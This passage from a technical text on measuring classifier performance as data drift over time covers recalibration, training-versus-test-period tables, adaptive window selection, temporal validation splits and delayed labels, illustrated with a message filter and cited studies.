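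*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that this guarantee requires a minimum sample. Limiting the false positive rate to 1% with 95% confidence takes at least 299 harmless messages, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. Harmless messages are plentiful, so the owner can limit the false positive rate with far fewer labels than it takes to measure the false negative rate. But the guarantee covers only traffic like the sample, as *Beyond AUROC* (2026) also stresses for monitors of language models.

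### Failures that need retraining

Recalibration and a new threshold can't fix a filter that ranks messages badly. When the service bans gambling advertisements, the filter still gives them the low scores they got when they counted as harmless. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch them would also flag every harmless message with a higher score. The service has to retrain the filter on new labels that mark these advertisements as harmful.

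*VX-One* (2026) reports such a failure in a security classifier after a strong concept shift. On the second day of the test, the classifier's AUC was 0.56, little better than guessing. Recalibration on earlier data reduced the calibration error only from 0.553 to 0.549, although the same methods worked on a day without the shift. Recalibration was also of limited use in a milder case, Liu's simulated auctions. It changed profit by less than 0.3%, while perfect knowledge of which displays would lead to a click would have raised profit by 75% to 97%.

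New training data help most if they cover the cases the model gets wrong. Pinelo and colleagues compared versions of their network by precision at the threshold that found 80% of the waves. Training on a wider variety of wave-free images raised that precision by 4.5 points, but bringing the share of waves in the training data closer to the real base rate did not raise it.

Retraining on too few new cases can make the ranking worse. When Ma and colleagues refitted their score on only 250 students, typically including 19 to 27 who had reported an attempt, the AUC fell by about 0.04. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* likewise found that refitting never beat recalibration and often needed much more data to match it. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), retraining every year over nine years of loan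 data gave a mean AUC of 0.661, while one retraining and two recalibrations gave 0.641. Whether the 0.02 gain justifies eight more rounds of retraining depends on the cost of the labels.

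## How the score depends on the date of the test

Once the filter is in use and its builders have stopped changing it, the service can label a new audit sample every month and score the filter on it. The scores form a time series, L_7(f) for July, L_8(f) for August and so on, each with some sampling error. The series can show a trend, a seasonal pattern or a sudden jump, which a single score for the whole period would average out.

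*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) reports a year of weekly scores for a BERT classifier trained once to classify questions from the Stack Exchange forums. Its AUC declined gradually. A second classifier, retrained every quarter on all the data up to then, had a much steadier AUC. Harder questions would have lowered both classifiers' AUC, so the first classifier's decline probably came mostly from outdated training data.

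### Training period by test period

The full comparison is a table with a row for each training cutoff and a column for each test period. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) write M_ij for the score of a model trained on data from every period up to i and tested on cases from period j. They train on a random 70% of each period's cases and keep the other 30% for testing. On the diagonal, where j = i, the test cases come from the last training period. Cells with j < i show scores on earlier training periods, and cells with j > i show scores on periods after the training cutoff.

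Within one row, a random test set gives a weighted average of the cells with j ≤ i, while a chronological test set gives one or more of the cells with j > i. The score from a single chronological split therefore depends on what Chow and colleagues call temporal luck.

Holzinger and Colletti filled in such tables for 21 image classifiers, using the yearbook photos that also appear in Wild-Time. Each row and column is one of 104 years between 1905 and 2013. The task is again to tell male from female students, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. The next table shows average accuracy for two of the training cutoffs.

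| Type of model | Trained to 1944, tested on 1944 | Tested on later years | Trained to 1978, tested on 1978 | Tested on later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 97.0% | 80.3% | 81.8% | 87.1% |
| Residual networks | 98.2% | 82.0% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Vision transformers | 91.0% | 70.7% | 67.8% | 73.7% |
| Multilayer perceptrons | 82.4% | 70.0% | 74.3% | 79.0% |
| Frozen pretrained models | 88.6% | 67.2% | 66.2% | 70.6% |

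Every model trained on photos up to 1944 did worse on later photos, but 18 of the 21 trained on photos up to 1978 did better on later ones. They did better because photos from most later years were easier. The 1978 photos were hard even for models trained on photos from that year, perhaps because many young men then had long hair. The drop from the diagonal to the rest of a row therefore depends on how difficult the cutoff year was.

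Holzinger and Colletti summarise a table by subtracting the average of the future cells from the average of the diagonal, and call the difference decay. The most accurate convolutional network had a decay of 13.7 points, and the smallest perceptron had 7.1. They conclude that models which fit their own period most closely degrade fastest. But the perceptron started at 69.4%, so it had less to lose. It lost 37% of its advantage over guessing, while the convolutional network lost 32%. Of all 21 models, the convolutional network also had the highest average accuracy on future photos, at 79.0%, so an owner who chose it for its score on the diagonal would have chosen well.

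Decay also mixes the effect of time with the effect of training set size. The models with the earliest cutoffs trained on the fewest photos and have the most future years. As a result, the earlier half of the rows contains about three quarters of the future cells but only half of the diagonal.

The same problem affects a curve of average accuracy against the number of years between training and testing. Holzinger and Colletti's curves fall to about 50% at the longest gaps, but only models trained on the earliest yearbooks have gaps that long. Models trained on 1905 alone scored between 45% and 51% on later years, which means they had learned nothing useful that could become outdated. A fairer curve would compare all the gaps on the same test years.

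### Excess loss

Comparing models within a column removes the difficulty of the test period, since every model in a column faces the same cases. Thomas and colleagues write L(s, t) for the loss on year t of a model trained on year s, and define the excess loss as

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

It measures how much worse the model does than one trained on the test year. This is the same idea as M − C, except that the comparison model is trained only on the late period instead of on mixed dates.

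Suppose three versions of the filter, each trained on one season's messages, have these error rates:

| Trained on | Tested on spring | Tested on summer | Tested on autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 5% | 10% | 7% |
| Summer | 6% | 8% | 6% |
| Autumn | 7% | 9% | 4% |

In the first row, the spring filter's error falls from 10 in summer to 7 in autumn because autumn messages are easier for every filter. Its excess error rises from 0 in spring to 2 points in summer (10 − 8) and 3 points in autumn (7 − 4), as the filter becomes more out of date.

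Thomas and colleagues measured excess loss on three large collections of web text, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. For every year in each collection, they trained a language model with 411 million parameters from scratch on the same amount of text, about 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the training year and the test year.

The drop in score also depended on the direction in time. Across the pairs of years, scores fell more when a model was trained on the earlier year and tested on the later one than when the order was reversed, as they did for the classifiers of German newspaper comments. An owner who tests a new filter on old messages, because those are the ones with labels, will therefore tend to underestimate how fast the filter goes out of date.

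Some of this drift comes from how the text is collected rather than from changes in what people write. The sharpest change in all three collections came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive they are drawn from, began to cover many more websites. The number of sites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. A messaging service could produce a similar jump in its own table by changing how it samples messages for labelling.

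For classifiers, *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) uses a relative version of excess loss. It compares the AUC of a model trained some years earlier with that of a model trained in the test year, and averages the percentage loss over the available test years. This percentage can make the loss look small because it is measured relative to the full AUC, though guessing alone gives an AUC of 0.5. For example, a fall from 0.80 to 0.72 is a relative loss of 10%, but it removes 27% of the model's advantage over guessing.

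### Loans issued from 2010 to 2018

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* trains a model to predict default using loans made between June 2007 and the end of 2009, then tests it without retraining on the loans of each year from 2010 to 2018. The model's AUC declined gradually after 2012 and averaged 0.608 over the nine years, compared with 0.661 for a model retrained every year on the previous three years of loans.

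The difference of 0.053 resembles an average excess loss, but two other things probably contribute to it. The lending platform was new before 2010 and made few loans, so the fixed model had much less training data. The retrained model also had information a lender would have lacked. For 2015, it trained on loans made from 2012 to 2014, and the researchers assumed that all those loans' outcomes were available. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), which uses loans from the same platform, gives a delay of 12 to 36 months before an outcome is clear.

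Slow outcomes can also distort the columns of the table. In the loan records used by *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), the share labelled as defaults is 15.6% for 2013 and 23.3% for 2016. Borrowers may have become riskier, or the records may leave out loans that were still running, in which case the 2016 figure covers only loans that ended early. The records contain too little information to tell these explanations apart.

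The nine-year study also measures how much the scores vary from year to year. For each pair of neighbouring years, the researchers added the absolute change in AUC to the absolute change in calibration error, then averaged these sums over the pairs. The average for the fixed model was 0.0321. To find a margin of error, they drew nine years at random with replacement and recomputed the average, repeating this 1,000 times. The resulting 95% interval, 0.033 to 0.078, does not contain the measured value.

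This is probably because the random draws put distant years next to each other. Neighbouring years have similar scores, so shuffling them creates bigger jumps than the real series had. For the same reason, last year's score should be a better guide to this year's than a score from a random earlier year.

### Forecasting the next score

Thomas and colleagues tested this idea on language models. They used the score from year t − Δ as a forecast for year t and measured how the forecast error depends on Δ, the age of the evaluation. The researchers did not change the models or train them on the tasks, so only the dates of the test questions varied.

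The first models tested were the two GPT-5.6 models, whose scores rose over time on the news questions and fell on the citation task. The forecast error grew steadily with the age of the evaluation for both models on both tasks. The news articles end in 2020, so the rise on that task can't be due to events after the models' training. On the citation task, a model has to choose among all the papers an article cites. If reference lists have grown longer, newer articles are harder for any model, which might explain part of the fall.

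The larger experiment covers 13 open models from four families and 12 dated data sets, on subjects such as patents, court decisions, medical abstracts and software vulnerabilities. Six Qwen3 models were tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning and counted twice, which brings the total to 19. Error again grew with age, over lags of one to eight years and one to 48 months. Large errors grew the most. Over the 48 months, the error that one forecast in ten exceeds rose by 2.5 percentage points.

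They then compared ways of forecasting the next period's score from all earlier ones. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points.

| Forecast | Next year | Next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model | 1.94 | 1.34 |

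Using only the latest score, instead of the average of all past scores, cut the error by 35% (about one percentage point) for yearly forecasts and by 20% (less than half a point) for monthly ones. Most benchmarks report this average when they combine questions from many years. The smaller error may be enough to change which of two similar models an owner prefers, although it doesn't always lead to a better choice.

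Exponential smoothing updates a running estimate e_t with each new score y_t:

e_t = α y_t + (1 − α) e_{t−1},

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Recent scores count most, but older ones still have some weight. It did slightly worse than the latest score for years and clearly better for months. Sampling error probably explains the difference. One of the medical data sets has about 740 abstracts a month, and a success rate of 70% on that many abstracts has a standard error of 1.7 points. With so much noise in the latest month, it helps to average over several.

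On LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems released from May 2023 to April 2025, the advantage of recent scores was larger. Forecasting from the latest month's score gave an average error of 8.5 points, against 15.5 for the average of all past months. Some of this advantage could come from leakage, because the models may have trained on the older problems, inflating their scores. Thomas and colleagues checked this by using only problems released after each model's training cutoff, both to make the forecast and to measure the score being forecast. The latest score still cut the error by 39%, compared with 45% when all problems were included.

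They also tested two Gemma 3 models on telling real Reddit posts from fake ones, with equal numbers of each in every year. Old evaluations again predicted performance less well than recent ones, so the effect doesn't require a changing base rate.

### How many months to average

The messaging service faces the same choice with its audits. A single month's error rate is up to date but noisy. Averaging over two years gives a more precise figure but includes months that may no longer be relevant. Han and colleagues derive a bound that accounts for both effects.

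Let B_j be the number of labelled messages in month j, and let μ̂_k be the filter's average loss on all labelled messages from the last k months, up to and including the current month t. The owner wants to know μ_t = L_t(f). If μ_{t,k} is the expected value of μ̂_k, then

|μ̂_k − μ_t| ≤ |μ_{t,k} − μ_t| + |μ̂_k − μ_{t,k}|.

The first term on the right is bias from using older months. Since μ_{t,k} is a weighted average of the monthly error rates, it can't be further from the current rate than the most different month in the window:

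φ(k) = max |L_j(f) − L_t(f)|, over the last k months j.

Adding a month can only raise φ(k) or leave it the same. The second term is sampling noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is no larger than

ψ(k) = σ √(2 ln(2/δ)/B) + 2R ln(2/δ)/(3B),

where B is the number of messages in the window, σ² is the average variance of the loss within a month, and R is the range of possible losses (1 for a plain error rate). This term generally shrinks as the window grows. The total error is therefore at most φ(k) + ψ(k), and the best window is the one that minimises this sum.

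### Steady drift

Han and colleagues work out the best window for a simple case, with one labelled message per period and an error rate that changes by at most Δ from one period to the next. The bias is then at most (k − 1)Δ and the noise is proportional to 1/√k. Apart from constants, the sum to minimise is

kΔ + 1/√k.

Its derivative with respect to k is Δ − ½k^(−3/2), which is zero when k = (2Δ)^(−2/3). So the best window is proportional to Δ^(−2/3), and the remaining error is proportional to Δ^(1/3). If drift becomes eight times faster, the best window is a quarter as long and the error doubles.

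Suppose the service labels one random message a day and has an error rate of about 5% that can change by up to 0.01 percentage points a day. The standard deviation of a single loss is 0.22, so for a window of k days, the sum of the maximum bias and the standard error is 0.0001k + 0.22/√k. This is smallest at about 107 days, where the bias is at most 1.1 points and the standard error is 2.1 points. Another window wouldn't reduce this sum, so the service has to label more messages to get a much better estimate.

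### The adaptive rule

The owner doesn't know the speed of drift, or whether the error rate changed gradually or all at once. Han and colleagues therefore estimate both terms from the data. Their rule has five steps:

1. For every window of k months, compute the average loss μ̂_k and the sample standard deviation of the losses.
2. Compute a noise allowance ψ̂(k) from a formula like the one for ψ(k), with the sample standard deviation in place of σ and a larger second term.
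3. Compare the window with every shorter window i. Take the difference |μ̂_k − μ̂_i| and subtract both noise allowances. If the result is negative, set it to zero, because noise could explain the whole difference.
4. Take the largest of these results as the estimated bias φ̂(k).
5. Choose the window with the smallest φ̂(k) + ψ̂(k), and report its average loss.

Suppose the filter's error rate jumped from 4% to 10% three months ago. The service labels 5,000 messages a month, and the monthly error rates, starting with the latest, are 10.2%, 9.8%, 10.0%, 4.0%, 4.0% and 4.0%. The table uses the settings from Han and colleagues' experiments, δ = 0.1 and R = 0, which leave only the first term of the noise allowance.

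| Months in window | Average error | Noise allowance | Estimated bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 10.0% | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 10.0% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 8.5% | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 7.6% | 0.41 | 1.39 | 1.80 |
| 6 | 7.0% | 0.36 | 2.04 | 2.40 |

The four-month average differs from the three-month average by 1.5 points. Subtracting the two allowances, 0.48 and 0.60, leaves an estimated bias of 0.42 points. The rule selects three months and gives the right answer, 10%, without information about when the jump happened.

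With fewer labels, the rule excludes fewer old months. With the same monthly rates but 2,000 messages a month, it would choose four months and report 8.5%. With 500 messages a month, it would choose all six and report 7.0%, because the allowances for the three-month and six-month averages add up to slightly more than the 3-point difference between them. An owner who looked at a plot of the monthly rates would probably notice the jump.

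The theory permits errors of this size. Suppose that all the windows' averages stay within their bounds, which happens with high probability. Two averages can then differ by at most 2φ(k) plus their two noise allowances, so the estimated bias φ̂(k) is at most 2φ(k). Now let k* be the chosen window and k any shorter one. By steps 3 and 4,

|μ̂_{k*} − μ_t| ≤ [φ̂(k*) + ψ̂(k*) + ψ̂(k)] + [φ(k) + ψ̂(k)].

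Because the rule chose k*, φ̂(k*) + ψ̂(k*) is at most φ̂(k) + ψ̂(k), so the right-hand side is at most 3[φ(k) + ψ̂(k)]. A similar argument covers windows longer than k*. The error is therefore at most three times the smallest achievable sum of bias and noise allowance. In the example with 500 messages a month, the allowance for three months is 1.9 points, and three times that is 5.7 points.

The formal guarantee also requires a smaller δ, which depends on the number of periods, and the true range R instead of zero. Both changes widen the noise allowances, so the experiments test a more responsive rule than the one the guarantee covers.

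Those experiments used the windows to choose among several models. The best of five fixed windows was 64 weeks for estimating the share of deep-learning papers among new machine-learning papers, and four months for predicting apartment prices in Dubai, which changed more abruptly. The adaptive rule's error was higher than the best fixed window's by about 40% for the papers and 3% for the apartments, but the best fixed window is only obvious afterwards. A one-week window for the papers had nearly three times the adaptive rule's error, and the longest window for the apartments had an error about a third higher than the adaptive rule's.

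### Abrupt changes

The guarantee concerns μ_t, the error rate in the latest month with labels. For next month, the owner has to add another term:

|μ̂_{k*} − μ_{t+1}| ≤ |μ̂_{k*} − μ_t| + |μ_{t+1} − μ_t|.

The labels collected so far don't limit how large the last term can be. A new scam that starts on the first of the month can raise the error rate by any amount, however carefully the service chose its window.

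The theory also assumes that messages are independent, so the noise allowance is too small when a campaign sends a thousand similar messages. The rule does not use trends or seasons, which Han and colleagues leave for future work. If scams peak before Christmas every year, last December may be a better guide to this December than November is, but any window that reaches back to last December also includes the eleven months in between. A forecasting method can learn such a pattern if it has several years of scores. Extrapolating a trend is risky, though. In Thomas and colleagues' yearly forecasts, a straight line did worse than repeating the latest score.

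Banks have long had to choose windows of this kind when they estimate possible losses from past market data. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) describes a method that selects the longest window whose estimate fits every shorter, more recent window about as well as that window's own estimate does. The method resamples the data within each shorter window to set how much worse the fit may be. In the 2008 financial crisis and at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, estimates from fixed windows adjusted late because they averaged the new losses with calm earlier months. Estimates from the adaptive windows adjusted sooner and had lower total forecast losses, though the method was not the best in every simulation. Even an adaptive window can shrink only after some of the new losses have arrived.

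Banking rules partly deal with this by requiring some risk estimates to include 12 months of financial stress in addition to recent data. The messaging service could likewise report the filter's worst past month next to its current estimate. That month shows how high the error rate has been, though the next change may push it higher.

On the German newspaper comments, past scores were too high as forecasts for March 2020, when the pandemic began. For the classifier trained only on earlier months, using February's F1 as the forecast would have been 0.068 too high, and using the average from November to February would have been 0.103 too high. For April, using March's F1 would have been off by only 0.007, but the average of all five earlier months would still have been 0.075 too high.

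## Splitting data to choose a model

Builders also use held-out scores to choose between models. Scores that predict next month's error poorly can still identify the best model. If every candidate filter does 3 points better on the held-out messages than it will in July, the best candidate still ranks first.

Developers use the validation data to choose a model. For neural networks, they also use it to decide when to stop training, because a network trained on the same examples too many times starts to memorise them.

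The chosen model's error rate on the validation set is usually lower than its true error rate. Suppose twenty versions of the filter all have a true error rate of 5%, and the builders test each one on 2,000 validation messages. Each measured rate has a standard error of about half a percentage point. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the twenty would show an error rate of about 4.1% on average. Real versions make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the bias, but the builders still need messages they didn't use in choosing the model to estimate its error.

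The validation and test sets can each be random or chronological, and the two don't have to match.

### Rankings on later test sets

Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024), in *TabReD*, looked at 100 data sets that researchers use to compare models for tabular data. They judged that 53 might drift over time, but only 15 had the dates needed for a chronological split. They then assembled eight dated data sets from industry, with tasks such as predicting loan defaults, house prices and delivery times.

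Rubachev and colleagues tested whether the split affects which model performs best by comparing four models on three chronological splits of each data set and three random splits of the same size. In six of the eight data sets, XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, had a smaller lead over neural networks on the chronological test sets than on the random ones. TabR, a network that bases each prediction on similar training cases, looked better on the random test sets, where it beat a plain neural network on two data sets and XGBoost on a third. The researchers suspect that decision trees may benefit from leakage between neighbouring dates.

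These results are a good reason to use a final test set that is newer than the training data. Rubachev and colleagues also validated on the newest data from before the test period. This seems natural, since the newest labelled messages should be the most similar to next month's.

### A random validation set

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept TabReD's test sets, which come later than the rest of the data, and changed only how they split the earlier data into training and validation sets. Each of the 11 methods they compared had better average test results with a random validation set than with one made up of the newest pre-test data. The average improvement was 2.17%, which combines increases in AUC for classification with decreases in root mean squared error (RMSE) for regression.

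The averages hide large differences between data sets, as the results for XGBoost show. The last column gives results for a third split, which Cai and Ye designed.

| Task | Validation on newest data | Random validation | Cai and Ye's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance offer accepted (AUC) | 0.961 | 0.963 | 0.963 |
| Shopping offer redeemed (AUC) | 0.576 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Loan default (AUC) | 0.863 | 0.845 | 0.864 |
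| House prices (RMSE) | 0.248 | 0.230 | 0.226 |
| Cooking time (RMSE) | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.479 |
| Delivery time (RMSE) | 0.546 | 0.547 | 0.552 |
| Travel time (RMSE) | 0.162 | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| Temperature (RMSE) | 1.470 | 1.457 | 1.470 |

With random validation, XGBoost improved by more than 7% on both shopping offers and house prices. The changes on the other six tasks roughly canceled out, and the AUC for loan defaults fell by almost 0.02. These results are good evidence that validating on the newest data can be a mistake, but weak evidence that random validation is generally better.

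### Training lag and validation bias

Cai and Ye attribute the advantage to training lag and validation bias. Training lag means that if the builders validate on June, the filter never trains on June's messages, which are probably the most useful ones for July. Validation bias arises when the validation data are closer in time to the training data than the test data are. If the builders train on January to April, validate on May and use the filter in August, they will choose the version that works best one month after its training data, but a different one might work best after four months.

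To separate these effects, Cai and Ye compared pairs of splits that differ in one respect. They used three models: a neural network, a retrieval model that works much like TabR, and an ensemble that averages the predictions of several networks. The table gives the change in performance on the future test, in percentage points of improvement over a common baseline.

| Change to the split | Neural network | Retrieval model | Ensemble | Average |
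|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data closer to the test period | +1.6 | +2.2 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| Validation data further from the training data | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Validation data older than the training data, not newer | −1.0 | −1.1 | −0.6 | −0.9 |

The comparison for training lag used the same validation and test sets throughout. The retrieval model gained most from newer training data, which makes sense because it needs training cases that resemble the new ones. But about three quarters of the average gain came from the house price data, and nearly all the rest from the shopping offer data. On the temperature data, moving the training data closer to the test period made all three models slightly worse.

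In their comparison for validation bias, Cai and Ye kept the training and test sets the same and varied the validation set. They plotted the neural network's loss over time on the cooking-time data. When the validation data were close to the training data, the network did better on the training period and worse on the test period. This fits their explanation, since choosing a model with a nearby validation set favors one that closely fits the training period.

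In the last row of the table, the validation data come from before the training period, which leaves the newest data for training. Cai and Ye measured how much the data differ between pairs of dates and found that, apart from weekly and yearly cycles, the difference depends mainly on the time between them. Data from a month before the training period may therefore differ from it about as much as data from a month after. Validating on older data made the models 0.9 points worse on average, less than the 1.6 points they gained from newer training data.

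### Validating on older data

Cai and Ye's own split therefore trains on the newest data and validates on older data that is about as far in time from the training data as the test period is. For a filter to be used in July, the service could validate on January and train on February to June. Across the 11 methods, this split gave an average improvement of 2.18% over validating on the newest data, practically the same as random validation did.

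The standard deviation of the test scores was on average 17% higher with Cai and Ye's split than with validation on the newest data, and 154% higher with random validation. But Cai and Ye ran the random method on three different random splits, with 15 runs on each, so its standard deviation includes differences between splits that a fixed split can't have. A builder who draws a single random split does run this extra risk, and could reduce it by drawing several and averaging the validation scores. The 154% is also an average of percentage increases, some of which were large because the starting value was tiny. For XGBoost on loan defaults, the standard deviation rose from 0.0005 to 0.0091.

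Validating on older data works less well if the cases are spread unevenly over time. Cai and Ye kept the number of validation cases fixed, so the validation set covered many more weeks in a quiet period than in a busy one. Their house-price and shopping-offer data sets were the most uneven and departed furthest from the assumption that older data work as well as newer data.

Models may also lose less accuracy on data from before their training period than on data from after it, as the classifiers of German newspaper comments did. Testing on January's messages could therefore overstate how well a filter will keep its accuracy. This matters little for the choice if all candidates are overstated equally, but the test might favor a filter that relies on long-running scams.

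### Fuel use on an icebreaker

Random validation can fail badly when the data contain near-copies. In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) predicted the fuel use of a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker from its speed, its draught, the wind and the waves. This task is regression rather than classification. The data are 3.9 million records from August 2024 to June 2025, taken once a second while the ship was cruising steadily, so neighbouring records are almost identical.

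Each model was trained on 80% of the training records and tested on the other 20%, once with a random split and once with the latest 20% as the test set. Ridge regression is a linear model that penalises large coefficients. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees.

| Model | R², random test | R², later test | RMSE, random test (litres per hour) | RMSE, later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
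| Random forest | 0.99 | −0.36 | 17 | 188 |
| XGBoost | 0.98 | −0.10 | 23 | 169 |
| Ridge regression | 0.80 | 0.84 | 77 | 65 |

A negative R² means a model does worse than predicting the average every time. Both tree-based models went from nearly perfect to useless, while ridge regression improved slightly. Anyone choosing a model by its score on a random validation set would have picked the random forest, which did worst of the six on the later records.

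Repeating the random split would not have revealed the problem. Chittamuru and colleagues drew ten random splits, and the standard deviation of each model's RMSE was less than 0.08 litres per hour. Agreement between random splits shows only that there are many records.

Near-copies explain why the trees did so well on the random test but don't fully explain why they did so badly later. Even with a second measurement of speed, the random forest's predictions on a separate set of later records stayed between about 450 and 850 litres per hour, while actual use ranged from about 230 to 1,150. A tree can only combine values from its training data, whereas a linear model can follow a rise or fall in fuel use beyond the conditions it trained on. The reversal may therefore be specific to tasks with a simple physical relationship between inputs and outcome. In this case, a formula with only speed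 cubed and draught beat every tuned tree model that used the same speed measurement.

Chittamuru and colleagues also tuned the models with three kinds of validation that don't shuffle the records, then refitted each chosen version on all the training records and tested it on the same later period. XGBoost's R² was 0.69 after tuning with a growing training period, 0.33 with separate blocks of time, and about zero with cross-validation over unbroken stretches, which trains partly on later data. The validation method made no difference to ridge regression, because the search chose the strongest available penalty each time.

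The size of the effect on XGBoost is uncertain. The paper also reports by how much XGBoost's squared error exceeded ridge regression's, and those figures imply that the difference between the best and worst schemes was less than a third as large. In the same figures, no scheme was always best, since the growing training period gave the best version of XGBoost with one set of inputs and the worst with another.

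### Scores from different dates

Builders who choose between finished models, such as language models from several companies, don't need a training split, so they only have to decide how to weigh scores from different dates. Thomas and colleagues tested this with the 19 open models whose scores they had forecast. From each possible shortlist, they picked the model with the highest forecast score and compared it with the model that then did best.

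For yearly scores, methods that account for dates roughly halved the share of choices that were more than two points worse than the best one, compared with averaging all past scores. Averaging failed worst at choosing a model to assign research papers to subject categories. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest average of past scores in all 11 test years, although Qwen3-32B with step-by-step reasoning was the best model in 10 of them. Llama's lead on older papers was large enough to outweigh the recent scores.

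For monthly scores, the latest score was a better forecast than the average of all past scores but led to slightly worse choices. Thomas and colleagues explain this by splitting each forecast error into two parts:

e_m = ē + (e_m − ē),

where e_m is the error for model m and ē is the average error over all 19 models on the same task and date. The shared part ē raises or lowers every forecast equally, so it can't change which model comes first. Suppose two models will score 90% and 91%. Forecasts of 85% and 86% are each off by five points but lead to the right choice, while forecasts of 91% and 90% are each off by only one point and lead to the wrong one.

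Using the latest monthly score reduced error by 20%, but by only 3.3% once Thomas and colleagues removed the shared part. The latest month apparently shows whether the questions have become harder, but gives little more information than the long average about which model is better. The forecasting model Chronos-2 still reduced error by 23.3% and did improve the choices. For yearly scores, using the latest score still reduced error by 25.5%, compared with 35.1% before the shared part was removed.

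How quickly old scores become less useful also depends on the subject. In another experiment, Thomas and colleagues used past evaluations to choose between language models trained on all available text and ones trained on only the last five years. The latest yearly evaluation identified the better model for the following year in 97% of cases. On general web text, five-year-old evaluations did so in only 51% of cases, about the rate expected by chance, but on medical and scientific papers the age of the evaluation made little difference.

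### From choice to release

These results support drawing the final test set from a later period than all the training and validation data, choosing the validation split by experiment, and refitting the chosen model on recent data before release.

The experiment must not use the final test data, because choosing a split by its score on them would inflate that score. If the service has labelled messages from January to December, it could reserve November and December for the final test. Using only the messages from January to June, the builders choose a filter with each kind of validation split, then score the chosen filters on July and August. They repeat this with later cutoffs and keep the kind of split that led to the best filters on average. With only a few cutoffs, differences of 1% or 2% may be due to chance, but large failures like the one on the icebreaker data should be obvious.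 Whichever split they use, all copies of a message should be on the same side of it.

Refitting usually helps because it removes the training lag. When Thomas and colleagues trained a language model to identify the type of flaw behind a software vulnerability, taking the same number of labelled examples from only the latest year instead of from all earlier years raised accuracy on the next year's data by 2.6 points on average. But the latest year wasn't always best when they gave pretrained models further training on a single year of text. It was best in every case for medical abstracts, but in only 12 of 18 cases for other research papers.

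However, the refitted filter is not the one the builders tested. If they tested a filter trained up to October and then refit it on all twelve months, they have no labelled messages left to test the new version. They also have no validation data for deciding when to stop training, so they have to fix the number of passes in advance. The new filter's scores may be on a slightly different scale, so the old threshold may no longer give the intended false positive rate.

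The builders can still compare the two versions by running both on January's live messages before they switch. Where the two filters agree on whether to flag a message, they are either both right or both wrong, so their error rates can't differ by more than the share of messages on which they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 300 of 20,000 messages, or 1.5%. Reviewers need to label only those 300 to find out which filter makes fewer errors. If the refitted filter is right on 200 of them and the old one on 100, the refitted filter's error rate across the 20,000 messages is half a percentage point lower. The comparison gives only the difference between the two error rates, so the builders would still need an audit sample to measure how often the new filter is wrong.

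## Labels that arrive late, or only for some cases

The owner of a classifier can't count its mistakes without the true labels, and many labels depend on later events. A cardholder may dispute a payment weeks after it went through, and a borrower may default years after taking out a loan. Some labels never arrive, because nobody looks at the case again.

In *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification*, Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025) review classifiers for continuous streams of data. They distinguish immediate labels, delayed labels and labels that never arrive, and call delayed labels the least addressed of the six problems they list for the field.

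### Label delay

Label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of its true label. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives the examples of card fraud, which a bank confirms after weeks, and loan default, which shows up months after the decision. On the lending platform discussed earlier, the delay is 12 to 36 months. With a delay of 36 months, a lender in October 2026 has complete outcomes only for loans made by October 2023.

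Suppose recipients have three months to report a harmful message. On 1 October, the newest messages with final labels are from the end of June. Under the earlier rule for outcomes that take time to settle, a chronological test on May and June can use training messages only up to the end of January. The score the owner sees in October is therefore for a filter trained on messages no later than January and tested on messages from May and June.

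The three-month gap in this test is realistic, because a filter refit on 1 October can't train on anything newer than June either. In the earlier example, where the error rate starts at 5% and rises by one point a month, monthly refitting with immediate labels kept it at 6%. With labels three months late, the newest training month is four months before the month of use, and the error rate is 9%.

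### Unconfirmed cases

Suppose 100 messages in a month are harmful. The filter catches 80 of them and also flags 50 harmless ones, so its precision is 80/130, or 62%. Its recall, the share of harmful messages it catches, is 80%. Two months later, recipients and reviewers have confirmed 60 of the 100 harmful messages, and the service's records list the other 40 as harmless. The measured precision and recall depend on which 60 were confirmed.

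| Harmful messages confirmed so far | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 62% | 80% |
| 48 of the 80 caught, 12 of the 20 missed | 37% | 80% |
| 56 of the 80 caught, 4 of the 20 missed | 43% | 93% |
| 40 of the 80 caught, all 20 missed | 31% | 67% |

In the second row, confirmation is equally fast for caught and missed messages. Recall is correct, but 32 harmful messages that the filter rightly flagged count as false alarms. In the third row, reviewers check flagged messages first. Most of the missed messages are still unconfirmed, so the filter seems to miss 7% of harmful messages instead of 20%. In the last row, recipients quickly report the messages that got through, while blocked ones wait for a reviewer.

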